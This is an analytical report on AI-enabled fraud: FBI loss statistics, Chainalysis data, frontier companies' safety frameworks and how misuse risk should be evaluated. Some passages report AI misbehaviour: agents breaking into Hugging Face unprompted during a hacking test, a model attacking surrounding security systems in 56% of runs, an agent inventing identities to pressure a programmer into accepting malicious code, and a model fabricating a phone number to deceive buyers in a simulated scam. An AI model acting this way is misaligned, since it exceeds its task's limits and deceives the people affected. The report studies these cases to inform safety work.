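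The forums also leave out much of organised crime, because scam syndicates train their own staff and don't need to ask strangers for tips. Yet all the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. So the forum studies are decent evidence that AI hasn't transformed small-time cybercrime, but weak evidence about the syndicates that steal the most.

### Four per cent of reported losses

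The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3%). The label means only that the complaint refers to AI.

This probably misses most of the cases in which criminals used AI, because victims can't tell. Someone who clicked on one of the German phishing emails couldn't have known that Phi-4 wrote it. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing complaints in the FBI's data, or 0.4%, mention AI. Many victims don't even know that a crime has occurred. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being defrauded.

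The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia carry out most of this kind of fraud, which cost victims $7.2 billion. If all of those groups use ChatGPT as Gressel's insiders did, AI played some part in about a third of all reported losses, eight times the amount that the FBI labelled as involving AI.

But AI can play a part in a scam without causing the loss. A scam worker who polishes a message with ChatGPT might have got the same money with an older script. A complaint can also refer to AI even if the criminals never used it. For example, someone who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" may well mention AI when reporting the loss.

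The FBI reads too much into one of its comparisons. It compares the $632 million lost to investment scams with a reported AI link to the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and says this demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but there would be the same gap if most of the scammers hadn't used AI.

### Do AI-related frauds cost victims more?

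The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. The difference is less dramatic if we use the FBI's figures to calculate the average loss for each type of crime.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss if AI-related | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Phishing | 803 | $12,800 | $1,100 |
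| Employment fraud | 691 | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 626 | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |

Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it makes up an unusually large share of the AI-related complaints. The FBI gives a crime type for 13,496 of those complaints. If each had involved the average loss for its type, the total would have been about $667 million. The actual total was $799 million, 20% more.

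AI might explain that 20%, but so might the length of complaints. Someone who has lost his savings probably writes a longer account than someone who has lost $200, and a longer account is more likely to mention AI. A few very large losses could also account for the high averages in the smaller categories, such as business email compromise. In romance and fake technical support scams, AI-related losses were smaller than average.

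Changes over time aren't clear evidence of an effect from text generators either. Between 2023 and 2025, losses to investment fraud rose by 89%, while losses to business email compromise rose by only 3% and complaints about phishing fell by 36%. If better writing were the main cause of losses, business email compromise and phishing should have grown quickly, because both depend heavily on a convincing message. Companies may have improved their filters and payment checks at the same time, which would hide part of the effect. People may also have become less likely to report phishing.

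Reported losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, were just over $5 million, despite much alarm about voice cloning. Many victims presumably never contact the FBI.

### Where the $6.3 billion comes from

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that losses to AI-enabled fraud were $6.3 billion in 2025. This isn't independent evidence, because it is the FBI's $893 million figure multiplied by 7.1.

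The 2025 update to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's $20.9 billion by the same factor to get $148.2 billion. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) explained when it published the original report that the factor comes from research which found that only 14% of financial fraud victims reported the crime to the authorities (1 / 0.14 ≈ 7.1).

The calculation assumes that people who don't report lose as much on average as people who do. Those who don't report probably lose less, since few people contact the FBI over a $50 loss. If they lost half as much, the multiplier would be about 4 and the AI figure $3.6 billion. The calculation could also underestimate losses, because some of the 14% reported to the local police or another agency and never appeared in the FBI's data.

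Multiplying by seven also doesn't correct for victims who report a fraud without realising that AI was involved. The FBI's AI figure leaves out their losses, and even a larger multiplier would leave AI's share of the total at 4.3%.

The $6.3 billion lost to AI-enabled fraud is already part of the $148.2 billion total, because the FBI applies the AI label to complaints it has counted under another heading. The press release says this fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, which makes it sound like an extra loss.

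### Do scammers who buy AI earn 4.5 times more?

Chainalysis has the most direct comparison between scammers who use AI and those who don't. It looked for known cryptocurrency scams that had made traceable payments to sellers of AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that these scams took in $3.2 million each, 4.5 times the $719,000 taken in by the others. Chainalysis says this suggests that the scams with these payments are more efficient and may reach more victims.

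In the same analysis, the operations linked to AI seem to earn more mainly because they receive more transfers, with little sign that each transfer is larger. They received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, according to The Next Web. ForkLog gives daily revenue of $4,838 for the operations linked to AI and $518 for the others, which works out to about $138 and $133 per transfer. These per-transfer figures are crude because they divide one average by another.

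AI could still be the reason these operations are bigger, because a model that chats with everybody brings in more victims. But their size could easily be the reason they are linked to AI. A gang that already has hundreds of staff can afford face-swapping software, and it makes so many payments that an analyst is more likely to spot one to an AI seller.

The comparison group is also flawed, because it includes gangs that pay for ChatGPT with a stolen credit card or run an open-weight model on their own computers. If most large syndicates use ChatGPT, the comparison is between scammers who bought specialist tools with cryptocurrency and everybody else. Including AI users in the second group would normally hide some of AI's benefit, so this error lowers the 4.5 figure, while the advantage of being large raises it. These data can't show which effect is larger.

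The results also depend on which operations Chainalysis has found. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) raised the company's year-old estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Much of the increase came from sellers on Huione, a marketplace for laundering and other services to criminals. An operation that deals with well-known sellers is probably easier to trace, and may also be more likely to have bought AI tools from one of them.

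Another Chainalysis figure is evidence against the idea that easily produced text is multiplying the number of victims. Investment Executive reports that the average loss to a cryptocurrency scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Total takings rose much less, from about $12 billion to between $14 billion and $17 billion. If the averages and totals cover the same payments, the number of payments fell by more than half. Chainalysis attributes the larger losses to better targeting. AI may have helped with that, but scammers would then be gaining by choosing richer victims rather than by reaching more people.

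### Separating cause from coincidence

No researcher can hand AI tools to a random half of the world's fraudsters, but existing records could get part of the way there.

Chainalysis could track each operation's revenue from several months before its first payment to an AI seller until several months afterwards, and compare the change with that at operations of the same size that bought the same tools later. If revenue rose only after the purchase, the tools probably helped, but if it was already rising, the operation may have bought them with money from its earlier success. Burns Koven (2026), testifying to the US Senate for Chainalysis, said that blockchain data could similarly be used to measure the effect of a strategy against scams.

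Records from inside a compound would be better still, because traffickers' own spreadsheets could show how much each worker brought in before and after getting access to a model. Workers in one building share the same bosses, fake trading platform and launderers, so a difference between them would be hard to attribute to how the money was cashed out. Koorimannil smuggled records out of Myanmar, so such documents exist.

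The FBI could ask everyone who reports a fraud to submit the messages and say whether there was a voice or video call, instead of relying on people to mention AI. Investigators could then match the messages with accounts that AI companies have banned. This would give a better count of the frauds in which criminals used a model, but it would not show how much less they would have stolen without one.

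Bans could help answer that last question. An AI company knows when it closed a gang's accounts, and a blockchain analyst may know what the gang earned in the weeks before and after. A sharp fall in income would be good evidence that the model had been helping the gang make money. Steady income would be harder to interpret, because the gang might not have needed a model or might have downloaded another one right away.

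## How developers and regulators set thresholds for misuse and for autonomy

A safety framework is a company's written plan for deciding when a model needs extra precautions before release or further training. Its basic parts are a named capability, a level of that capability, a test for that level, and the response required if a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives someone with basic technical training enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to make a known weapon. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, covering five stages from the first idea to releasing the weapon. An internal advisory group reviews the results and can ask for slower, more thorough tests, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI must have adequate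 safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical, the next level up. The company's leaders can reject the advisory group's advice.

A company may announce that a model has reached a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, says that the company has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they were.

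### The levels in 2026

The table simplifies the main levels in three companies' frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April.

| Company | Misuse | Autonomy and AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Greatly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons; replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones | Being able to commit serious sabotage when trusted with sensitive access; replacing all the company's researchers or doubling the pace of AI progress |
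| OpenAI, High | Helping a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon; automating attacks on fairly well-protected computers | Helping each OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would |
| OpenAI, Critical | Helping an expert create a dangerous new biological threat; breaking into many well-protected systems unaided | Fully automating AI research |
| Google | Helping enough with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks to add severe expected harm; manipulating people on a similar scale (exploratory) | Being stealthy enough to undermine human control; greatly accelerating or automating AI research |

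Much of the last column concerns models' ability to speed up AI research, which isn't an autonomy risk in itself. The companies track it because it could soon lead to models with every other dangerous ability. OpenAI also studies whether models can operate for long periods or copy themselves without human direction, but it hasn't set High and Critical levels for those abilities.

OpenAI's levels may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced the rewrite in August, after an unreleased model undergoing testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for hacking. In September, OpenAI was still classifying Astra under its 2025 levels.

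Anthropic has weakened one of the commitments behind these levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, its policy has separated its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

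OpenAI and Google can also take other companies' models into account. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stricter than the competitor's and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google may treat the added risk from releasing a model as low if similar models are already public with few safeguards.

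Applied to fraud, that reasoning would excuse almost any new model, because criminals can already download one that writes good scam emails. The companies do define some of their levels against older baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. With those baselines, a new model's uplift doesn't look smaller just because last year's models were already capable. But a company can still take last year's models into account when it decides what safeguards to require.

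### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company covered by the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. It must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

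The company must also look for other risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society among the areas to consider. Mass surveillance could fall under fundamental rights, but the company is automatically required to assess only the four named risks.

But the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model might pose such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so a 14-billion-parameter model trained on ten trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, a twelfth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but the presumption does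 not cover models like those in the German phishing experiment.

### Why many small harms don't count

OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fraud arguably meets three of these five conditions. It is plausible because small models help with it, measurable because researchers can count clicks and conversions, and newly possible because personalised emails at three cents each weren't available in 2021.

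Fraud does not meet the severity condition, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. All the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $20.9 billion, about a tenth of $200 billion, and most of that money would presumably have been lost without AI. Fraud also fits the last condition poorly, because the losses build up gradually and banks can sometimes recover the money.

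Death counts and dollar losses don't measure the main harm of surveillance. A government could wrongly detain 9,999 people after a model flags them, without killing anyone or destroying any property.

The definition in OpenAI's legal document sets a much lower threshold and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The FBI's total losses for AI-related complaints are close to $1 billion, but they are spread across more than 22,000 complaints. At the average loss per complaint, a single incident would need roughly 25,000 victims to reach $1 billion. It is unclear whether a person who used a model to defraud that many people would have caused one incident or 25,000.

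Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It addresses other concerns through its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society. A company can therefore ban an account for harm that its framework does not cover, as happened with several of the operations described earlier.

### Two decisions about persuasion

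Persuasion was one of the original categories in OpenAI's framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category when the company dropped it in April 2025. OpenAI also removed the "low" and "medium" labels, saying they had played no part in its preparedness work.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risks didn't meet its definition of severe harm and because many of them needed society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where a piece of content came from. It said it would continue to ban political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations.

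Later that year, Google's AI division instead added a level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. It presented the addition as a way to put existing work into practice. The level is still exploratory in the 2026 version of the framework because research into manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

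The companies disagree less than these decisions suggest. Google also expects harm from manipulation to develop fairly slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it recommends against very burdensome measures to protect the model from theft. But it still considers moderate precautions appropriate, whereas OpenAI excludes manipulation from its definition of severe harm.

OpenAI has since had to return to harmful manipulation, one of the four risks named in the EU code. The company's 2026 legal document includes this risk but gives no worked-out levels for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing beforehand.

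OpenAI has the better argument about bulk propaganda. The success of Rybar's tweets depended on how many followers each account had, which a test of the model's writing would not have measured. But monitoring can't help when propagandists run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Google has a better case for conversations, where frontier models have out-persuaded elite debaters. But its definition covers only changes that happen over the course of interactions with the model, so it would exclude someone who uses a model to write thousands of posts, however many people the posts reached.

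### Does misuse really come first?

For any one crime, such as the invoice fraud, a model should need no more ability to help a person than to do the whole job alone. This may not hold across different crimes, since helping to design a new pathogen may take more ability than breaking into a poorly protected computer without human direction.

The table gives rough judgements about how capable a model has to be before it helps with each kind of harm.

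| Harm | Ability needed | What the person adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | Low | Targets, a story and a bank account | Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters got clicks from 10% of recipients |
| Romance scams | Low for drafting messages, moderate for the whole scam | The fake investment and the final pressure to pay | Scam workers use ChatGPT daily; very small models failed to complete simulated scams |
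| Bulk propaganda | Low | A political aim and an audience | Some models of 7 to 13 billion parameters matched the best of 2024 |
| Sorting people for surveillance | Low to moderate | Data, officers and tolerance of errors | Small models guessed traits about three-quarters as well as GPT-4o |
| Attacks using known software flaws | Moderate | Targets and attack software | Britain's cyber agency reports attacks with cheap open-weight models |
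| Attacks on well-protected infrastructure | Very high if the person lacks expertise | Sometimes little more than a goal | OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level |
| A known biological weapon | Uncertain | A laboratory, materials and manual skill | Novices gained a lot on computer tasks but not clearly in the laboratory |
| A new biological weapon | Very high | Money and a trained team | Anthropic sets the level at replacing world-leading specialists |

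With phishing and bulk propaganda, misuse clearly becomes a concern before autonomy does. The small models in those studies were useful for these tasks long before anyone worried that models of that size might escape human control.

Biology is harder to judge, as two trials with novices show. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from genetic material. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. About four people with models (5.2%) and about five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

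The trial had too few successes to rule out a useful amount of help from models. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so on these tasks, unlike in the invoice fraud, a person sometimes made the result worse.

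The two results are compatible if novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill. Fraud requires no comparable skill, so we can learn little about biological weapons from the phishing results. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much the strongest models of December 2026 would help.

Even competent people need a very capable model to make new biological weapons, because the work left to the model is extremely difficult. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs from leading programmes, and sets its threshold at a model that could replace a specialist with perhaps only a few hundred peers in the world.

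Anthropic's decisions suggest that the biological threshold came shortly before the one for automated research. The company introduced stronger protections against biological misuse with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. The following February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said it was becoming harder to rule that out with confidence. Both judgements were precautionary, so the nine-month gap is only weak evidence about the order.

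### When the same ability creates both risks

In hacking, the most serious misuse and autonomy risks can begin at almost the same level of model ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company put Astra at Critical because, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Someone with little skill could misuse such a model just by giving it a target, and the model could also do damage if it ignored the limits on its task.

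This has already happened on a smaller scale. During a hacking test called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

OpenAI then built a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard hacking tasks. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs. Astra never attempted it, although it was better at hacking. Above a certain level of ability, whether a model causes this kind of harm depends heavily on how well it stays within limits.

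The breach is consistent with the claim that weak models are useful to criminals first, because the agents involved were strong hackers, but it shows that the claim doesn't extend to every harm. For example, a well-protected power grid may be safe from a malicious beginner until models are nearly good enough to attack it on their own.

### How high should the floor be?

One good reason to set a high floor for the severity of harm is that some losses are permanent. Trial and error is a terrible way to handle engineered viruses because nobody can reverse a pandemic. It is reasonable for phishing, since a bank can sometimes refund a customer and an AI company can learn from one fraud before the next.

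Safety teams also have limited time and computing power. Constantin puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's closest monitoring at about 20%, which is a lot to use on every possible misuse. OpenAI defends its high threshold as a way to give the worst risks attention that matches their size. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly narrowed its levels to threats that need the strictest controls.

Fraud is also already illegal, and police, banks and regulators all work to stop it. This argument is much weaker for surveillance, since the government carrying it out may also write the laws and run the courts.

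A threshold that counts only large single events misses small harms that add up. If AI raised the losses reported to the FBI by 5%, the increase would be just over $1 billion a year, more than the figure OpenAI's legal document uses for a single incident. The evidence so far can't show whether AI has had an effect of that size.

Knowing the total harm across companies and years might not change what any one company did, since each new model would add very little to it. Adding up that harm is a more natural job for a regulator than for a company deciding whether to release a model.

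In April 2026 Google took a small step towards lower thresholds by adding "tracked" levels, with matching precautions, for risks that are significant but not severe. These levels cover misalignment and weapons of mass harm, and Google may add others. A level for fraud could fit this design, but Google hasn't proposed one.

### Limits on risk itself

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose setting a limit on risk first and deriving capability levels from it, which makes it possible to compare rare disasters with frequent small harms. Suppose one model brings a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $200 billion disaster, and another is certain to add $200 million of fraud each year. Both have an expected loss of $200 million a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers only the disaster, but both models would exceed a limit of $100 million a year in expected losses.

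A regulator could set a stricter limit for irreversible disasters than for other harms, much as aviation rules require more serious failures to be less likely. This would at least make the weighting of harms explicit, instead of leaving it implicit in the definition of an "incident".

The main obstacle, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The risk of fraud should be easier to estimate than the risk of a pandemic because thousands of frauds happen every year, though working out how many would have happened without AI is much harder than counting them.

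A limit on risk also won't always translate into a useful capability threshold. In the German experiment, personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%. With Heiding and colleagues' medium conversion rate and $136 payoff, that increase is worth about 14 cents per email. Criminals would need to send roughly 700 million personalised emails to add $100 million in losses. The small models were already good enough to write them, so the limit would have to apply to how much criminals use the models. A company can monitor use on its own service, but nobody can count the emails written with a downloaded copy.

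## What evaluators should measure, and in what order

Most evaluations give a model a task and score what it produces on its own. That suits autonomy risk, where the model would have to do everything itself, but it can understate or overstate misuse risk. A model that can't run an invoice fraud may still write the 3,000 emails the fraudster needs. Another may write them perfectly but add nothing, because the fraudster can already download a model that writes them well enough.

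*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* tested how 14 models respond to criminal requests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, graded the answers on a six-point scale of how usable they were. When the testers disguised their purpose, average scores ranged from 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with its safeguards trained away. Larger and newer models didn't score higher. In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, AISI concludes that the risk is determined by safety training rather than ability.

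But a refusal gets the lowest score, so a low score can mean either that the model couldn't help or that it refused. Even though scores showed no trend with size, a large model could still be more useful than a small one to someone who had removed the safeguards from both. AISI also had no comparison group of people using a search engine, and relied instead on experts to judge what a search would have found.

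### The smallest model that works

Evaluators would do better to start with one job at a time, testing progressively larger open-weight models with their refusals removed and recording the smallest that does the job well enough. A model with 14 billion parameters is enough for phishing emails, and one with about 3 billion is enough for guessing personal traits from posts. Once evaluators know that a downloadable model is good enough for a job, they have little reason to test every new release on that job unless defences improve and the old model stops working.

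For crimes committed for money, the natural standard for "well enough" is the cost per successful attack. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, measured this for a scam in which a seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten current models each played both the seller and four kinds of buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, and the computing cost was at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters got paid in 89 of its 120 conversations as the seller.

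The buyers were models instructed to act as if they wanted the furniture, so the payment rate is weak evidence about real people. The cost per conversation, about 1.5 cents, is more informative. If only one real buyer in 100 paid, the scammer would spend $1.50 on computing for each $70 fee, and at one in 1,000 he would spend $15. He would also need marketplace and payment accounts, which Squire left out of the study.

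Squire's results also show why evaluators shouldn't just count refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to play or warned the buyer in only 7 of 120 conversations. In another 88 it kept playing the seller but agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer just as well.

### A trial with real people

Simulated victims can't show how much a new model adds for a criminal who already has an old one. Researchers have run several trials with people for biological weapons, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares, but they mostly ask whether a model can make up for missing expertise. In fraud the likely gain is saved labour. A trial for phishing could work like this:

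1. Recruit office workers and teach them all the same phishing method, so that differences in knowledge matter less.
2. Assign them at random to three groups. Everyone gets web search, templates and software for sending bulk email. One group gets no language model, one gets a small open-weight model from early 2025, and one gets the new model with its refusals switched off.
3. Give everyone one working day, a long list of email addresses and a bonus for each success.
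4. Count the emails each worker produces, send a random sample of up to 200, and record how many recipients click, enter a password or report the message.
5. From the sample, estimate how many passwords each worker's whole output would have collected per hour of work. Add up wages and computing to get the cost per password.

The relevant comparison for a release decision is between the new model and the old one. Comparing the old model with no model shows how much risk earlier releases have already added.

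The group without a model is the hardest to control because its members may still use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. A bonus makes people try harder, but it also gives them a reason to cheat. Researchers should run the trial in one supervised room and block AI sites. They should also watch how people use the models, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends. In that study, the AI confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment, which a pass-or-fail result wouldn't have revealed.

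The number of workers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *s*² / *d*²

where *s* is the spread (standard deviation) of the logarithm of passwords per hour, *d* is the logarithm of the smallest improvement worth detecting, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on how sure the researchers want to be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims, which makes *z*₁ 2.81. An 80% chance of detecting a real effect makes *z*₂ 0.84.

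Suppose *s* is 0.7, which means that about two-thirds of workers get between half and twice the typical result. Detecting a doubling then takes 28 workers per group, or 84 in all, and up to 16,800 recipients. Detecting a 50% improvement takes 80 per group and up to 48,000 recipients, nearly as many as in the Walmart study. The 0.7 is a guess, so the researchers would need a pilot first. (A worker who collects no passwords has no logarithm, so the final analysis should use a statistical model for counts.)

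Recipients can't consent to a particular email without spoiling the test, but their employers can agree to the study and tell staff months ahead that simulated phishing is coming and that they can opt out. The fake login page should discard whatever people type and immediately show an explanation of the study. Employers should get only totals, so that nobody is punished for clicking, and the emails should avoid frightening subjects such as layoffs or sick relatives. An ethics board would have to approve the design.

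A stolen password doesn't always lead to stolen money, so a second trial could measure how often a message would lead to a payment. With their employer's agreement, researchers could send finance staff a fake request to change a supplier's bank details and count how many phone the supplier before complying. Romance scams are harder to study, because no ethics board would let researchers trick people into falling in love.

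### Added risk

A trial measures uplift, but deciding how to respond also requires knowing how well people can defend themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) offer a framework for this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They focus on marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add to what existing technology and closed models already make possible. The table applies their six steps to personalised phishing with small models.

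| Step | Personalised phishing |
|---|---|
| Threat | A fraudster with little money emails staff to steal passwords |
| Existing risk | Generic emails already got clicks from 5.9% of comparable staff in Germany |
| Existing defences | Spam filters, reports from staff, multi-factor authentication |
| Added risk | Clicks rise to 10.4%, at three cents per email |
| Ease of defence | Security keys work whoever wrote the email, but every employer has to buy them |
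| Uncertainty | The click rates come from one university, and nobody measured the money lost |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They also worked through two cases themselves and judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, since hackers had long had automated tools for that. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images, because people can tune an open model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop.

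The assessment of software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence at the time that criminals had used open models this way, but by October 2026 an open-weight model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. They also cited spam filters as a defence that catches phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, yet the filter in the German study flagged one of 3,949 emails. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the assessment as models and defences change.

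Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or cover risks nobody has thought of.

### Which tests can change a decision?

Some people think evaluators should spend more of their effort on harm that is already happening. Fraud costs people billions of dollars a year, and researchers can measure it by counting clicks and payments, whereas the worst autonomy risks are still forecasts. It seems odd to assign the best testers to a disaster that may never happen while scammers are taking people's savings.

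Supporters of autonomy testing can accept all of this and still argue that a test is useful only if its result could change what somebody does. If old models are good enough for phishing, holding back a new one won't stop phishers, whatever the test shows. Autonomy tests can still produce surprising results. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, reports that in one AISI test an agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code, without being told to deceive anyone.

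A small calculation shows when each side is right. The value of a test is how much it lowers the expected cost of the best decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company can spend $50 million on extra safeguards that completely prevent a harm, and can run a test that always gives the right answer.

| What the test looks for | Harm if the model has it | Chance that it does | Best choice without a test | Value of the test |
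|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better phishing emails | $10 million | 50% | No extra safeguards | $0 |
| A new skill, such as talking romance-scam victims into paying | $300 million | 30% | Extra safeguards | $35 million |
| Dangerous autonomous behaviour | $10 billion | 2% | Extra safeguards | $49 million |

The phishing test is worthless because even a bad result wouldn't justify spending $50 million. For the new scam skill, the company would buy the safeguards without a test, because the expected harm is $90 million. With a test, it would buy them only 30% of the time, so their expected cost would fall by $35 million, to $15 million. The autonomy test works the same way.

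The $300 million figure is based on the assumptions that the skill would cause $600 million of fraud a year and that downloadable models would catch up after six months. AISI found that two recent downloadable models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the delay were one month or less, the safeguards would prevent at most $50 million of fraud, and this test would be worthless too. So the reply is right about phishing, where downloadable models have already caught up, but wrong about a new criminal skill that they don't yet have.

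The case for studying present harm is even stronger when somebody other than the AI company has to decide. Suppose banks could hold every first payment to a new recipient for a day. The delays would cost customers $300 million a year, and the hold would prevent either $500 million or $50 million of fraud, with equal probability. The expected saving is $275 million, which is less than the cost, so without more evidence the banks shouldn't hold the payments. A trial on some customers that established which fraud figure was right would be worth $100 million, more than any test in the table.

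Real tests sometimes give wrong results, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The 2% is also much harder to estimate than anything about fraud. If the chance were 0.1% instead, the autonomy test would be worth only about $10 million. The test would be worth nothing to a company that intended to release the model whatever the result.

### Adapting to models that are already out

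If no evaluation result could keep a good enough model from criminals, evaluators' effort is better spent on the later steps of the crime. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, reducing the harm from models while taking as given which models exist and who has them. They argue that controlling the models themselves blocks good uses along with bad ones and gets harder as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

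"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" describes three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against the invoice fraudster, a bank can check identities before it opens accounts, a bookkeeper can phone the supplier, and the bank can recall the payment. Evaluators could directly measure how long it takes to open an account in a false name, how many bookkeepers make the call, and how much stolen money is recovered.

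Payment checks are difficult because victims send the money themselves. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that the password, device and timing all look normal to the bank. It also cites a US Senate investigation that found the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. Banks have less reason to pay for better checks when they rarely bear the loss.

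Identity checks fail if the scammer supplies the evidence. In Squire's experiment, buyers who wanted to know the seller's identity paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the model played along, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three kinds of buyer. But Kimi K3 made up a phone number for 16 of these cautious buyers, and all 16 paid. The bookkeeper's call is safer because the number was already on file.

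Software that warns people about scams would help, but it isn't reliable enough to replace these checks. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on sorting 2,742 messages into scam, clean or uncertain. The best model got 65% right, while answering "scam" every time would have scored 47%. The models were old, so current ones may do better.

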